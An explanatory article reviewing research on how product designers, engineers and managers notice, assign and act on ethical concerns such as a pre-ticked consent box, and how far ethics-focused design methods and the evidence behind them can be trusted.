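# How technology practitioners handle ethical dilemmas in everyday product work, and whether structured design methods help

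## Product teams, ethical dilemmas and how they have been studied

Apps, websites and AI systems result from many small decisions, such as which option a form selects by default, which metric a team tries to raise, which data trains a model and when to launch. Researchers call the people who make these decisions practitioners. The term covers anyone whose job shapes a digital product, mainly engineers, data scientists, designers, user researchers and product managers.

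Some product decisions can hurt people who have no part in making them. Practitioners sometimes foresee the harm, and a growing number of researchers have asked them what they do when that happens. Others have designed workshops, card decks and checklists to help. It is harder to say whether those aids change the products, because hardly anyone has run an experiment to find out.

### From idea to release

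Companies organise product work differently, but the stages are similar enough to follow one small feature through them. Suppose an online shop wants more people on its mailing list and considers using a pre-ticked consent box at checkout, in a country where this is legal.

Engineers may not be involved when a team first develops a product idea. *Set up a service team at each phase*, the UK government's staffing advice for its own digital services, lists a developer as optional in the first phase, discovery. That phase calls for someone with product management skills, a user researcher and a service designer. At the shop, a product manager could settle on a bigger mailing list as the goal before any engineer has heard of it.

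The goal then becomes a list of tasks. Many teams use Scrum, a way of working in short cycles that Ken Schwaber and Jeff Sutherland first presented in 1995. *The Scrum Guide* (2020) calls for an ordered list of tasks, the product backlog, and makes one person, the product owner, accountable for the order. In many companies this is the product manager. Anyone who wants the list changed has to convince that person. The developers alone decide how to build what they take from it.

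That split leaves many decisions open. "Add newsletter sign-up to checkout" is a complete task description, but it doesn't specify whether the box starts ticked. The designer may decide this when drawing the screen. If the designer forgets, a developer will decide it while writing the code, perhaps without noticing. According to *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020), developers usually have the most influence over ethical matters when they turn a task into working software. The paper gives the example of a team told only to keep birds off a property, which can weigh several ways of doing so.

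Scrum teams also keep a "Definition of Done", a written quality standard that work must meet before release. A team could add a rule about consent boxes to it.

Next, the shop might run an A/B test, which shows two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares them on a chosen metric. *A/B Testing* (Quin, Weyns and colleagues, 2023) reviews 141 studies of these tests and describes three phases. In the first, the design phase, the team writes a hypothesis, selects the users, sets the duration and chooses the metrics. In the second, both versions run on the live product while the system records what users do. In the third, the team usually applies a statistical test and decides whether to release the winner to everyone, develop it further or design another test.

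The metric a team chooses can affect which design it picks. A ticked box will almost certainly collect more sign-ups than an empty one, so a team that counts only sign-ups will choose the ticked box and count customers who never meant to subscribe as successes. A team that also counted complaints and cancellations might read the same test differently. Quin and colleagues found 493 uses of a metric across the studies they reviewed. Of these, 225 measured engagement, such as time on a site or number of bookings, 82 measured clicks and 64 measured money. Only 34 tracked unwanted effects, such as people unsubscribing, and 17 tracked user feedback. These proportions are a rough guide at best, because they come from published tests and the reviewers classed a metric as engagement when a company kept it vague for business reasons.

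The last step is the release decision, when someone with authority approves, delays or stops the launch. It can be a formal event or hardly an event at all. Scrum teams may release finished work to users mid-cycle, and Schwaber and Sutherland warn against treating the review meeting at the end of the cycle as a gate to release. British government services have a named service owner with authority over every aspect of the project.

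Control over a product is spread across several roles. In the UK government's *What each role does in a service team* (2023), the product manager sets priorities for each cycle and accepts finished tasks, the user researcher plans studies and reports the findings, designers shape what users see, and developers build the service and advise on what is technically feasible. The user researcher therefore has much more influence over what the team knows about its users than over what it does with that knowledge. Only the content designer and technical writer have duties that include challenging unsuitable requests. The product manager has the broadest influence. In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) describe product managers as owning a product from the first idea through delivery and later revision, often without the computer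 science training that engineers have.

These jobs have begun to overlap more. For *Vibe Coding in Product Teams*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 product team members about "vibe coding", in which a person describes a feature in ordinary language and an AI system writes the code. Designers, user researchers and product managers were making working prototypes this way, although many participants used it only for early drafts and personal projects. If nobody specifies a default in such a prototype, the AI model may set it.

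### Concerns, dilemmas and methods

An ethical concern is a practitioner's belief that a feature or practice may harm or wrong someone. The shop's designer has one if she thinks the ticked box will subscribe people who did not choose to sign up. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) collected real concerns from software engineers. One respondent worried about a sign-up form that stored what people typed before they pressed submit. Another had built a shop page with a false warning that stock was nearly gone.

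An ethical dilemma is a work decision in which every option sacrifices something the practitioner thinks is owed to someone. For example, days before launching a website for claiming a state benefit, a team may discover that blind people's screen-reading software cannot handle one of the pages. Delaying the launch would make every claimant wait longer for money, but going ahead would leave blind claimants unable to apply. An ethical concern can be easier to reason about, as when a designer is quite sure that a tick box should start empty.

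Journalists and researchers often use "dilemma" more loosely. The typical case in IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) is a developer who dislikes a task and fears losing a well-paid job. Acting on that concern could cost the developer money, but it becomes a dilemma in the stricter sense if, for example, the developer's family depends on the salary.

An ethics-focused method is a structured procedure meant to bring ethical questions into design work. A very simple one would be for the shop's team to spend half an hour, before drawing the checkout page, listing everyone the page affects and what each of them might object to. In *Surveying a Landscape of Ethics-Focused Design Methods*, Chivukula, Li and colleagues (2023) gathered 63 published methods. They included methods that build in at least one concept or commitment related to values or ethics.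 They distinguish a method as its inventor describes it from the method as designers use it, when they may adapt it, combine it with others or break it into parts, and they analysed only the descriptions. Their collection is therefore good evidence that practitioners have many methods to choose from, but it doesn't show what happens when they use one.

### What kinds of evidence exist

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) gives the widest view of the research. Responsible AI is the industry's name for work on the fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and accountability of AI systems. The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They kept 161 peer-reviewed studies that involved people working on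 AI in industry. The earliest is from 2019, and more than half appeared in 2023 and 2024. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they were reviewing, so they know the field well but are partly assessing their own work.

Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 of the 161 papers with an average of 27 participants. Surveys appeared in 28 papers and workshops in 26. Three papers used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people do their work and asks about it as they go, and two reported controlled experiments. The categories overlap, since 18 of the workshop papers also included interviews.

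Interviews are a good way to learn how a decision unfolded and why it made sense to the person involved. *Dimensions of UX Practice that Shape Ethical Awareness* (Chivukula, Watkins and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with eleven practitioners who work on user experience, or UX, meaning how a product looks and behaves for the people using it. The researchers did not define ethics and mostly avoided the word, asking instead about experiences such as a time when a stakeholder's decision had made the person uncomfortable. This lets people raise problems that no list of principles would have prompted. But the researchers found participants through professional networks, social media and earlier studies, and all of them worked in North America. Interviews with eleven people recruited this way can show that a problem exists and how practitioners experience it, but not how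 common it is.

Relying on volunteers is a problem for the whole field, because people who care about ethics are more likely to agree to talk about it. Widder and colleagues recruited 115 survey respondents, partly through online channels devoted to software ethics, and then interviewed 21 of them. They say their results cannot show how widespread any concern is. They also warn that people describe themselves flatteringly and reinterpret events once they know how things turned out.

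Interviews also miss the ethical decisions that developers don't notice making, and this gap is harder to fix with better recruiting. Based on interviews with 40 developers, *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023) concludes that developers often do not realise how many ethical decisions they make. A developer who absent-mindedly leaves a consent box ticked, for example, would not know to mention it in an interview.

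Surveys reach more people and allow comparisons between groups, but they give less detail. They can estimate how common a view is if the sample resembles the population, which it often doesn't. Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed software developers in Silicon Valley. IT Brew reports that, of the 421 people surveyed in 2024, over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 74 percent said they would build a feature that restricts "certain human freedoms or liberties". The second figure measures stated intentions about a hypothetical and rather vague request. Some of those developers would surely balk at a real one, and some who answered no would probably comply if their own manager asked.

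Ulloa and colleagues had an unusual chance to compare survey answers with behaviour, on a question with little moral weight. In 2025 they emailed a survey to 5,111 product managers in one division of Microsoft, and 885 of them, or 17 percent, completed it. For those who agreed, the researchers compared how often people said they used generative AI with the usage logs of Microsoft's own assistant. The correlation was 0.37, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. Part of the mismatch arose because the question covered all such tools and the logs only one. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about self-reports on more delicate matters. In the same survey, 49 percent of the product managers without staff to supervise said they regularly take steps against problems such as bias and misinformation in these tools, but the researchers had no logs to check this against.

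Workshops let researchers watch people reason together over a shared task, often using a new tool, and quickly find out which instructions are confusing. The groups are small, averaging 12 people in the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed. The researchers also provide the time, the topic and a facilitator, which a team may lack in an ordinary week, so a method that works well in a workshop may not work as well in everyday product work.

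Observing practitioners at work shows their behaviour more directly than any of these designs. Few such studies exist, partly because they are slow and require a company to give the researcher access. They also produce detailed knowledge of only one or two teams, which may be unlike others.

Only an experiment can separate the effect of a method from the effect of the kind of team that chooses to use it. A team that adopts a checklist probably cared more about ethics to begin with, so a better product afterwards is weak evidence that the checklist helped. Experiments address this by assigning people to conditions at random. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) summarises one study along experimental lines, in which researchers gave software dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional developers to see whether a professional society's ethical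 guidelines influenced their decisions. The study's weakness is that participants judged written cases, with no deadline and no colleague waiting for the answer. Product companies already run experiments, and the papers in Quin and colleagues' review contain 198 of them, including tests of the font colour of search results. Assigning whole teams to work with or without an ethics method would be a much bigger undertaking, and an employer would have to agree to it.

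All this affects how far readers can rely on the review itself. Deng and colleagues conclude that awareness of responsible AI has grown, that tools have spread and that teams are still short of time and staff. These conclusions rest mostly on what practitioners told researchers, so they are more reliable as evidence of how practitioners see their work than of what they do.

The record is also mainly Western. The reviewers count 130 of 161 papers with participants from the United States, 62 with participants from the United Kingdom or Europe, and nine with participants from Asia. Elsewhere they say that 38.42 percent of studies recruited in the United States, which is inconsistent with the first count, though Americans are the largest group on either figure. Fewer than half of the papers reported participants' gender and race, and many of those noted that white and male participants were overrepresented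 relative to the people who build AI worldwide or are affected by it.

Deng and colleagues left studies of general software work out of their review, so it would not have covered the consent box. Evidence on that work has to come from other sources, such as Widder and colleagues or *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners in several countries and a range of roles. The search for papers ended in August 2025, and most of the 161 papers concern older AI systems that predict or classify, with little on generative systems that write text and code. The reviewers say it is unclear whether findings about expertise, documentation or accountability carry over to generative AI. Yet in the Microsoft survey, which ran between April and June 2025, 62 percent of the non-supervising product managers said they already used generative AI daily or almost daily. The reviewers also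 say that leading AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, need study.

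## How practitioners notice a problem and decide whose job it is

A pre-ticked consent box becomes an ethical concern only when someone on the team sees it as one. The designer of a shop's checkout page has to realise that the box could wrong someone, which is easy to miss among the other boxes and buttons. She then has to work out whom it could wrong, perhaps customers in a hurry or people who don't read the language well, and weigh their interests against the shop's wish for a longer mailing list. She also has to decide whether this is her job, since the product manager set the goal and the company may employ a lawyer who checks consent forms.

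If she stops at any of these points, the box stays ticked, and nobody looking at the finished page can tell where she stopped. Anyone who wants to help her needs to know, because a reminder might be enough for a designer who never noticed the box but would do little for one who noticed it and decided it was the lawyer's job.

### Ethical sensitivity

Researchers who study medicine, accounting and other professions call the ability to get through these steps ethical sensitivity. Karen Boyd and Katie Shilton adapted the concept to teams that design technology, drawing on 108 studies from 1985 to 2020. They wanted something that researchers could observe, such as someone pointing out a problem or asking whom a feature would hurt, because a team's engagement with ethics can't be seen directly.

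The concept has three parts. Recognition means noticing that a situation raises an ethical question. Particularization means working out the details, such as who has a stake in the outcome and what the team could do about it. Judgment means deciding what to do. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) developed a digital guide to help people with particularization and judgment. She also examined how documents describing a dataset might make people more sensitive to problems in it.

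Earlier research mostly treated ethical sensitivity as a quality of individuals, but in a product team different people can supply different parts of it. At the shop, a customer service agent might recognise the problem from complaints, a user researcher might find out which customers the box catches, and the product manager might make the judgment. The team could then handle the box well without any one member doing all the work. But if the agent has no way to reach the product manager, the team could fail even though every member is thoughtful.

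Lindberg and colleagues divide the process similarly into noticing, reflecting and reacting. *The Turn to Practice in Design Ethics* (2025), a review of research on ethics in everyday design work, cites them among a growing number of researchers who study what designers actually do. Noticing is roughly the same as recognition, and reflecting covers much of particularization and judgment. Reacting usefully adds what the designer does next, since a designer can judge the ticked box to be wrong and still leave it alone. People don't always take the steps in order. For example, a designer may react to a vague discomfort by asking a colleague, and learn what the problem is only from the answer.

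### What designers do at work

Researchers have rarely watched practitioners notice an ethical problem and decide whose job it is. *Ethical Mediation in UX Practice* (Gray and Chivukula, 2019) reports one of the few attempts. Two researchers observed three UX designers at work for seven to ten hours each and then interviewed them, without defining ethics for them beforehand. The designers' names are pseudonyms.

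John worked remotely for an agency that had assigned him to a chat service a client used to find and hire job candidates. His team discovered that the client could track everything candidates did after logging in, including what they typed before they pressed submit. The client hadn't disclosed this. John was uncomfortable and frustrated, and called it "gray territory". But the contract didn't cover that part of the service, so his team didn't try to fix the problem or look into it further.

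John noticed the problem easily, but he decided whose job it was so early that he never learned much about it, such as whether the client stored the text or who read it. His agency sold clients a fixed amount of time at a fixed price, which gave him a reason to treat anything outside the contract as somebody else's concern. But he was wary of projects that took advantage of poor people or minorities, and he used his position to help the agency turn them down.

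James, who led a design team at an agency, saw his job more broadly. One client, a start-up that made a planning tool for marketers, wanted more free users to pay. Its chief executive proposed getting people excited about a function during the trial and then revealing that it cost extra. James reasoned that this would logically lead to making some functions a pain for anyone who didn't pay, and he called the business model unsustainable and "dangerous" to users. He didn't object to charging for features, but he couldn't see why anyone should pay $40 just to look at a colleague's project, and he decided to meet with the client about pricing. James believed that clients hired his agency for its judgment, which made their prices partly his business, though John would probably have called them out of scope.

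The third designer, Martha, worked for a company that sold network tools to other businesses. Managers chose the features by comparing costs and benefits, and her team made them easier to use. The observers saw little that looked like ethical deliberation, and Martha felt unable to address the wider social effects of her work. This may be because screens for configuring a network raise few ethical questions, or because Martha had stopped looking for questions she had no power to answer.

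Gray and Chivukula call what these designers faced ethical design complexity. As they work, designers have to keep fitting together their personal habits and commitments, their employer's structure and goals, and what they know about ethics from education or professional life. The employer can narrow what a designer considers, as John's did, but a designer can also influence the employer. James taught junior colleagues that the agency didn't use fear to persuade people, so they presumably learned to notice it. With three designers and less than 27 hours of observation, the study gives a good picture of how this works but can't show how often designers behave like John.

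The interviews by Chivukula and colleagues widen the picture, though less than the number of participants suggests. Their data partly overlap with an earlier study, and three of the eleven practitioners match John, James and Martha in education, years of experience and type of employer. The researchers describe five dimensions of UX work that shape ethical awareness:

- the influence that UX has on company strategy
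- conflicts with people who stand in the way of a decision the designer thinks right
- the design activities that a practitioner values
- efforts to educate oneself and one's stakeholders
- thinking about what a product could lead to in future

Most participants put great trust in design activities such as user research and usability testing, and Chivukula and colleagues detected an unstated assumption that acting on research leads to a better outcome for users. But a usability test of the shop's checkout page would probably find no problem with the ticked box, since it slows nobody down. Chivukula and colleagues also suggest that practitioners who see their work as scientific or "data-driven" may find it easier to keep an ethical distance from the resulting decisions.

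The participants disagreed about who should learn more. Many felt that UX practitioners already knew enough about ethics to make informed decisions, and most held their managers responsible for further ethical education. One designer, Cathy, thought business owners needed to learn about ethics more than her team did. The participants may well have been right about their managers, but their view of their own knowledge is less reliable because people are poor at judging what they fail to notice.

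*Engagements and Articulations of Ethics in Design Practice* (Dindler, Krogh and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with eleven practitioners at small and medium-sized design consultancies in Denmark. The researchers asked each of them to bring examples of projects in which ethics had mattered, and all of them could discuss ethical issues at length. None used a method or tool for dealing with these issues or reported a formal procedure at work. They talked to colleagues when an issue came up, or relied on what one of them called a gut feeling.

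The biggest decisions came before any design work started. Several consultancies refused to work for tobacco or weapons companies, and managers sometimes asked employees for advice about a doubtful client. One designer said her consultancy had some hesitation about its work with a betting firm because the product might feed addiction, but it also wanted to make betting more sociable and enjoyable. Consultancies and clients then settled the project's purpose and values in their first meetings, and later questions tended to be narrower. A designer who joins after those meetings may notice a problem that others have, in effect, already made a decision about.

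Relying on talk requires few resources and lets people discuss problems that no checklist covers. But it depends on somebody speaking up, and several of the Danish practitioners said that people often made ethical judgments implicitly, in the code or the interface, without raising them with anyone. Dindler and colleagues also point out that Danish workplaces tend to have flat hierarchies and involve employees in decisions. The informal approach might work much less well in a company where junior staff rarely talk to managers.

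Unlike consultants, designers employed by the company that owns the product usually can't turn down a client. *What 96 Designers Taught Us About Harm* (Namer and Joines, 2025) reports a survey of these in-house designers from May and June 2023. The 96 respondents worked in the United States on products for customers and had at least three years' experience. The researchers recruited them through design communities, newsletters and social media. Fifty respondents said that ethics and harm came up in team discussions only occasionally or never, and four said that they came up daily.

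Even so, 39 respondents felt confident that they could identify potential harm from their work, and only 20 felt unconfident, though nobody tested whether they could. The least experienced group had the highest share of extremely confident people, which Namer and Joines suggest may be because beginners overrate themselves. Newer designers might also have learned more about harm in their training, but the numbers are too small to tell. The rating scale also couldn't separate recognition from particularization. One respondent said they understood the general kinds of harm, but not how harm would arise in their own industry.

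Namer and Joines also asked what got in the way, and let people choose several answers. The most common was conflicting goals (65 mentions), followed by lack of time or resources (61), lack of knowledge or training (57), resistance from stakeholders (52), and company or team culture (42). Only lack of knowledge or training is clearly about noticing a problem. The other barriers can also stop someone who has already noticed one, so training alone would leave most of them in place.

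When asked what would help, 70 of the 96 respondents chose tools or checklists, including 24 of the 39 who already felt confident. Dozens of methods are already available, so this choice suggests that the existing ones don't reach designers or don't fit their work. A few respondents worried that checklists would oversimplify ethical questions. Because respondents volunteered, the survey probably missed many designers who see no point in thinking about harm.

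### Awareness since 2019

Awareness of responsible AI seems to have grown, at least among people who build AI. Deng and colleagues define awareness as recognising that responsible AI exists and matters to one's organisation, whether or not one has to act on it. In studies published between 2019 and 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until a researcher asked, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Privacy was the main exception, because of laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Participants in more recent studies could usually explain why responsible AI mattered, even when it wasn't part of their job.

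Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and the same 26 again in 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, the practitioners perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, however much experience they had with responsible AI work. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of change than comparing studies that recruited different people. But the practitioners were describing a change in their field, and ChatGPT was released between the two rounds, in late 2022, so they may partly have been reporting that people were talking more about AI.

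Survey evidence shows a similar trend. Marie Oldfield asked practitioners about fairness in 2024 and compared the answers with a 2019 study. A larger share now called it an important concern, although the samples and designs differed. Some of the trend may also reflect practitioners learning what they are supposed to say, after several years of company principles and press coverage. Someone who would have answered "that isn't relevant to my work" in 2019 may now call fairness important without looking at a dataset any differently.

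That vocabulary can be sophisticated. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine AI practitioners, who traced bias to historical inequality, assumptions that exclude people and pressure for speed, and insisted that technical corrections alone could not make a system fair. Many also described employers that enforced ethical standards weakly, so the practitioners' insight evidently hadn't determined what their organisations did.

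Where practitioners work affects what they notice. Europeans often traced their awareness to the GDPR, Australians to their government's AI ethics principles, and practitioners in the United States and Britain to company policies and public debate. Deng and colleagues also report lower awareness in several studies of Asian practitioners, though some of that evidence can be read differently. In a 2023 comparison, American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners expected it to narrow income gaps between regions. The Chinese practitioners had also thought about how the technology affects disadvantaged people and reached a different conclusion, but Deng and colleagues treat their answers as a sign of low awareness.

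### Which concerns come first

A practitioner who knows that ethics matters may still look for only some kinds of problems. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that asked practitioners to compare responsible AI concerns, and report that privacy ranked highest across them. When the designers in Namer and Joines's study had to name the single most important type of harm, more of them also chose privacy (35) than any other type. The law probably explains much of this, since a privacy mistake can bring a fine.

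The surveys' rankings differ after privacy. In two of them, including the 217-person *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, practitioners ranked fairness and transparency below concerns such as safety, reliability and accessibility. In the other two, fairness and transparency ranked fairly high. The surveys reached different kinds of people in different settings, so there may be no single ranking.

One of the four, *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022), also surveyed the public. Its respondents were 743 people representative of the US population, 755 crowdworkers (who do small online tasks for pay) and 175 AI practitioners. They first picked the five most important of twelve values, each with a short explanation. They then rated individual values in particular situations, such as a clinic using AI to predict disease or a streaming company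 using it to recommend films. Finally, they said what developers should do when two values conflict, for example when more accurate predictions require more sensitive data.

On average, the practitioners rated the values as less important than the public did. They put fairness first more often, while the public gave more weight to safety, privacy and performance. This is consistent with the finding that practitioners rank privacy highly, because a group can put privacy at the top of its own list and still care about it less than other people do.

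Respondents disagreed most about trading fairness against performance. The practitioners aren't obviously wrong here. A patient may want the most accurate diagnosis available and think little about whether the system works equally well for other groups, while a developer who has read about biased models will think of that immediately. Jakesch and colleagues say that opinion research can't replace ethical reasoning. Still, a team that relies on its own intuitions risks checking thoroughly for the harms it finds most salient but only briefly for those its users fear most.

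The make-up of a team could matter too. Women and Black respondents, who are underrepresented among people who build AI, rated the values as more important than other groups did. But people who reported having faced discrimination were no more likely than others to prioritise fairness, while liberal-leaning respondents were. A company therefore can't assume that hiring someone from a disadvantaged group will give it a fairness expert. One of Namer and Joines's designers complained that the burden of spotting harm already falls disproportionately on women and underrepresented groups.

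### When the work is split up

Even a team that notices a problem may see only a small part of the product. Engineers build software from modules, self-contained pieces that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. This is good engineering, since it lets the shop take card payments through somebody else's module without learning how banks settle accounts. It also gives each developer a natural place to stop asking questions.

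David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for a 2023 study. Guidelines on responsible AI include questions for engineers about how their systems might cause harm, but many of the engineers felt unable to answer them or didn't think it was their job. They often considered the questions the responsibility of people earlier or later in what they pictured as a supply chain. For example, someone who trains a general-purpose model can say that harm depends on how customers use it, and a customer can say that the problem was already in the model when they got it.

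Both can be partly right. Suppose one company trains a language model, a second uses it to build a tool that ranks job applications, and an employer buys the tool. Suppose also that the tool ranks older applicants too low. The model's developer never sees the applications, the toolmaker doesn't know what data the model was trained on, and the employer sees only a ranked list. Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues call this limit on what each party can see the "accountability horizon". Deng and colleagues add that the limit can prevent even a willing company from checking for bias, because another organisation may hold the sensitive data the check requires.

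The limit also applies to later uses of a product. Ruth, a product manager in Chivukula and colleagues' study, worried that customers could use her company's tools to build web forms that collected people's information without consent, but she felt that the company had no control over a product once it had sold it. One could object that the company still chose which functions to include and could have made consent hard to leave out.

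AI companies often pay outside firms to label data, for instance by marking which comments are abusive. The labellers may spot a biased instruction because they apply it hundreds of times a day. But several studies in Deng and colleagues' review found that labellers had few ways to raise such concerns, and that contractors and tight deadlines separated them from the AI team.

### The case for handing a question over

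Passing an ethical question to someone else is sometimes sensible. A single product can raise questions about privacy law, disability, security and statistics, and no designer can master all of these subjects. A designer who insists on answering every ethical question alone may do more harm than one who asks a specialist.

Research on fairness toolkits, software that measures and sometimes reduces differences in how a model treats groups of people, supports this argument. In one study that Deng and colleagues review, practitioners who wanted to prevent sex discrimination removed or ignored the data on people's sex. That often fails, because a model can infer sex from other details, and without the data the team can't easily measure the difference in treatment. In another study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then used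 selected metrics to defend their model. These practitioners had noticed a problem and accepted responsibility for it, but they lacked the knowledge to deal with it. More than 120 of the 161 papers in the review report similar gaps in expertise or training, even among practitioners whose job includes responsible AI.

Outside experts can also notice problems that a product team overlooks. Healthcare professionals who worked with AI companies, for example, raised conflicts between medical ethics and the commercial push to launch quickly.

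But specialists can only work on problems that someone reports to them. John didn't have to understand privacy law to ask his client whether candidates knew about the tracking, and his agency had even hired consultants to help it act ethically. He could reasonably leave the solution to others, but he is harder to defend for treating the contract as a reason not to find out more, because that left any specialist without the information to act. Dividing the work well seems to require that everyone can recognise a possible problem and knows whom to tell, even if only a few people can solve it.

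The handover can fail in both directions. Deng and colleagues describe engineers who couldn't explain fairness test results to managers and designers, and experts in ethics, law or design who couldn't turn a policy into instructions engineers could follow. In either case, a company may employ people with all the necessary knowledge but use very little of it when making a decision.

Generative AI makes it less clear who the specialist is. A model that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan gives one kind of answer, which a statistician can compare across groups. A system that writes text can produce almost anything, and practitioners told researchers that they struggled to say what a fair output would be or which groups it might affect. In studies from 2023 and 2024, UX researchers and policy officers also found these systems more opaque than earlier ones. The people who know most about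 the model often work for another company and may know very little about the product's users. If the shop has an AI system write its checkout page, the model's developer will never see the consent box, so someone at the shop still has to notice that it is ticked.

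## What practitioners do once they have a concern

Suppose the shop's designer notices the pre-ticked box and decides it is her business. She could say nothing, or leave the box unticked in her design without telling anyone. She could argue that pre-ticked boxes are bad for sales, tell her team that using them is unethical, or take the matter to the product manager's boss. If none of that worked, she could refuse to design the page, resign, organise with colleagues or go public.

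The risk to her career rises roughly in that order, but it also depends on her circumstances. Resigning may be less risky for a designer with savings and a good reputation than complaining is for a colleague whose visa depends on the job.

Much of the evidence on the riskier responses comes from Widder and colleagues, who surveyed and interviewed software engineers in 2022. Their 115 survey respondents had written code for an average of 17 years, and nearly nine in ten lived in North America or Europe. Only one of the 21 interviewees worked for a big technology company at the time. Many of these engineers felt unable to get their concerns resolved, despite their experience and well-paid occupation.

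Practitioners' chances of success depended partly on how much of the business their concern called into question. One interviewee reported an error in safety simulations for construction cranes while crane accidents were in the news. His colleagues welcomed the report, investigated and found a data entry mistake. Another worked for a payday lender and objected to the lending itself. He saw no point in telling the founders, because he would be "asking to shut down the business". The ticked box is between these two cases, because the shop can untick it without changing what it sells, but somebody has to accept a shorter mailing list.

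### Silence and quiet fixes

Staying silent protects the designer's job but doesn't help the customers, though it isn't always cowardly. For *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) spoke to a woman at a technology company who had heard that she was "too negative at work" and was trying to save her disagreements for what she felt most strongly about. That could be sensible, since colleagues may stop listening to someone who objects to everything, but she might also get used to holding back. A participant at another company found it hard to object in large meetings where colleagues were filling the chat with praise for a new technology.

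A quiet fix does more for the customers. The designer can draw the box empty and move on, and developers can handle many small problems the same way. One engineer in the 2022 interviews considered software quality "the core of ethics", which would make careful everyday work a large part of a developer's duty.

When someone fixes a problem quietly, nobody else learns why. A new product manager who wants more sign-ups may tick the box again without knowing that anyone ever objected. Larger fixes also take time that a manager has to approve. One interviewee's boss wanted a workplace app to show where employees were at all times, although most of them had installed it on their own phones. The interviewee proposed switching the tracking off whenever someone left the work site. His manager agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but turned the proposal down as too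 much work.

### Soft resistance and values levers

A designer who needs other people's agreement can look for reasons they already accept. For *Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals' Values Work*, Wong (2021) interviewed UX professionals at large American technology companies and observed their meetup events. Many were trying to change their companies as well as their products, and they did so through the companies' own routines and language, an approach Wong calls soft resistance.

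The tactics had three goals: to make room for UX professionals' expertise in decisions about values, to make values visible and relevant to colleagues, and to change how the organisation worked. At the shop, the designer might ask to join the meeting where managers set the goal for the mailing list. She might play her colleagues a recording of a customer who can't understand why the shop keeps emailing him, or get a rule about consent boxes added to the team's Definition of Done.

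Practitioners often recast ethical concerns as business problems. One engineer whom Widder and colleagues interviewed was working on facial identification, which determines who is in a picture. He worried about bias and surveillance, but he told his managers that the team was too understaffed for such a hard project. They agreed to switch to facial verification, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person, so he got what he wanted without having to persuade anyone that surveillance was wrong.

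The tactic worked for him, but it is weak because hiring five more engineers would have removed the reason he gave without addressing his real objection. Another interviewee suggested making a virtual reality product more inclusive and pointed out that a well-known competitor let people choose their skin colour and play with one hand. Her company refused because "nobody asked for it".

The shop's designer could run into the same problem. Suppose she argues that ticked boxes annoy customers and cost the shop money. The product manager could run an A/B test and find that the ticked box earns more, even after counting complaints and lost customers. Her own argument would then support keeping the ticked box. She could still say that it is wrong to subscribe people who didn't choose it, but her colleagues might wonder why she hadn't said so earlier.

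Wong calls these tactics partial and accepts that they often rely on the industry's own ways of thinking, but argues that they can still bring about change. This seems right, at least for the short term. A customer who is spared unwanted emails benefits just as much if the designer made the case by talking about revenue. The gain is likely to last longer if the designer uses it to establish a rule, because the next designer won't have to win the same argument.

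Some activities make values easier to discuss. Katie Shilton called them values levers in a 2013 study of a university lab that was developing phone apps to collect data about people's daily lives. When the lab's designers tried the apps on themselves, for example, they could see how much the data revealed, and privacy became a practical design question. Working with people from other disciplines also prompted discussions about values.

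A values lever can work even if nobody on the team has an ethical goal in mind. If everyone at the shop had to buy something through the new checkout page with a personal email address, several would probably end up on the mailing list by accident. The designer could then raise the problem without accusing anyone. But a lever only starts a discussion, and a shop faces more pressure to sell than a university lab does, so the shop's team might laugh about the emails and still keep the box ticked.

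### License to critique

Telling colleagues directly that something is wrong is riskier, and how much riskier depends on what the team considers reasonable to say. Researchers call the freedom to criticise a "license to critique", a term from work by Christensen and colleagues on companies' environmental standards. They argued that a standard can make some criticisms legitimate while implying that all others are illegitimate, so companies have to deliberately make room for wider criticism.

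Widder and colleagues applied the idea to AI ethics in a 2024 study. They recruited 16 people in four existing teams, three from two multinational companies and one from an activist group concerned with policing and prison technology. Each team played the card game *What Could Go Wrong?* for 90 minutes. In each round, the players drew a card naming a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, and combined it with cards such as "blind user" or "locusts" to think of possible harms. The researchers then interviewed all but one player about how the game compared with their usual discussions.

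Colleagues often limited discussion of a concern by calling it out of scope, which meant that the team wouldn't deal with it now, whether or not it was valid. Engineers sometimes dismissed a possible harm as an "edge case" that would never happen. Companies' ethics procedures could also narrow the discussion. One participant said that her employer's internal tools covered matters such as the use of protected demographic data more than effects on society.

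Teams need some limits on what they discuss. A team that debated whether the shop should send marketing emails at all would struggle to finish the checkout page. But if every meeting has a narrow agenda, there may be no meeting where anyone can raise wider questions like that one.

People also adjusted what they said depending on who was listening. One participant discussed privacy and fairness with her whole group, but talked with only some of its members about AI taking people's jobs. Another spoke during the game about surveillance software on company laptops and the exploitation of workers, and said she wouldn't have done so with managers present. A woman without an engineering background tended to doubt herself when an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed to be wrong. One team played with its manager and said everyone could speak freely. Reviewing the ethics of products was that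 team's job, so its members had more practice than most, and they may also have been reluctant to criticise their manager to researchers.

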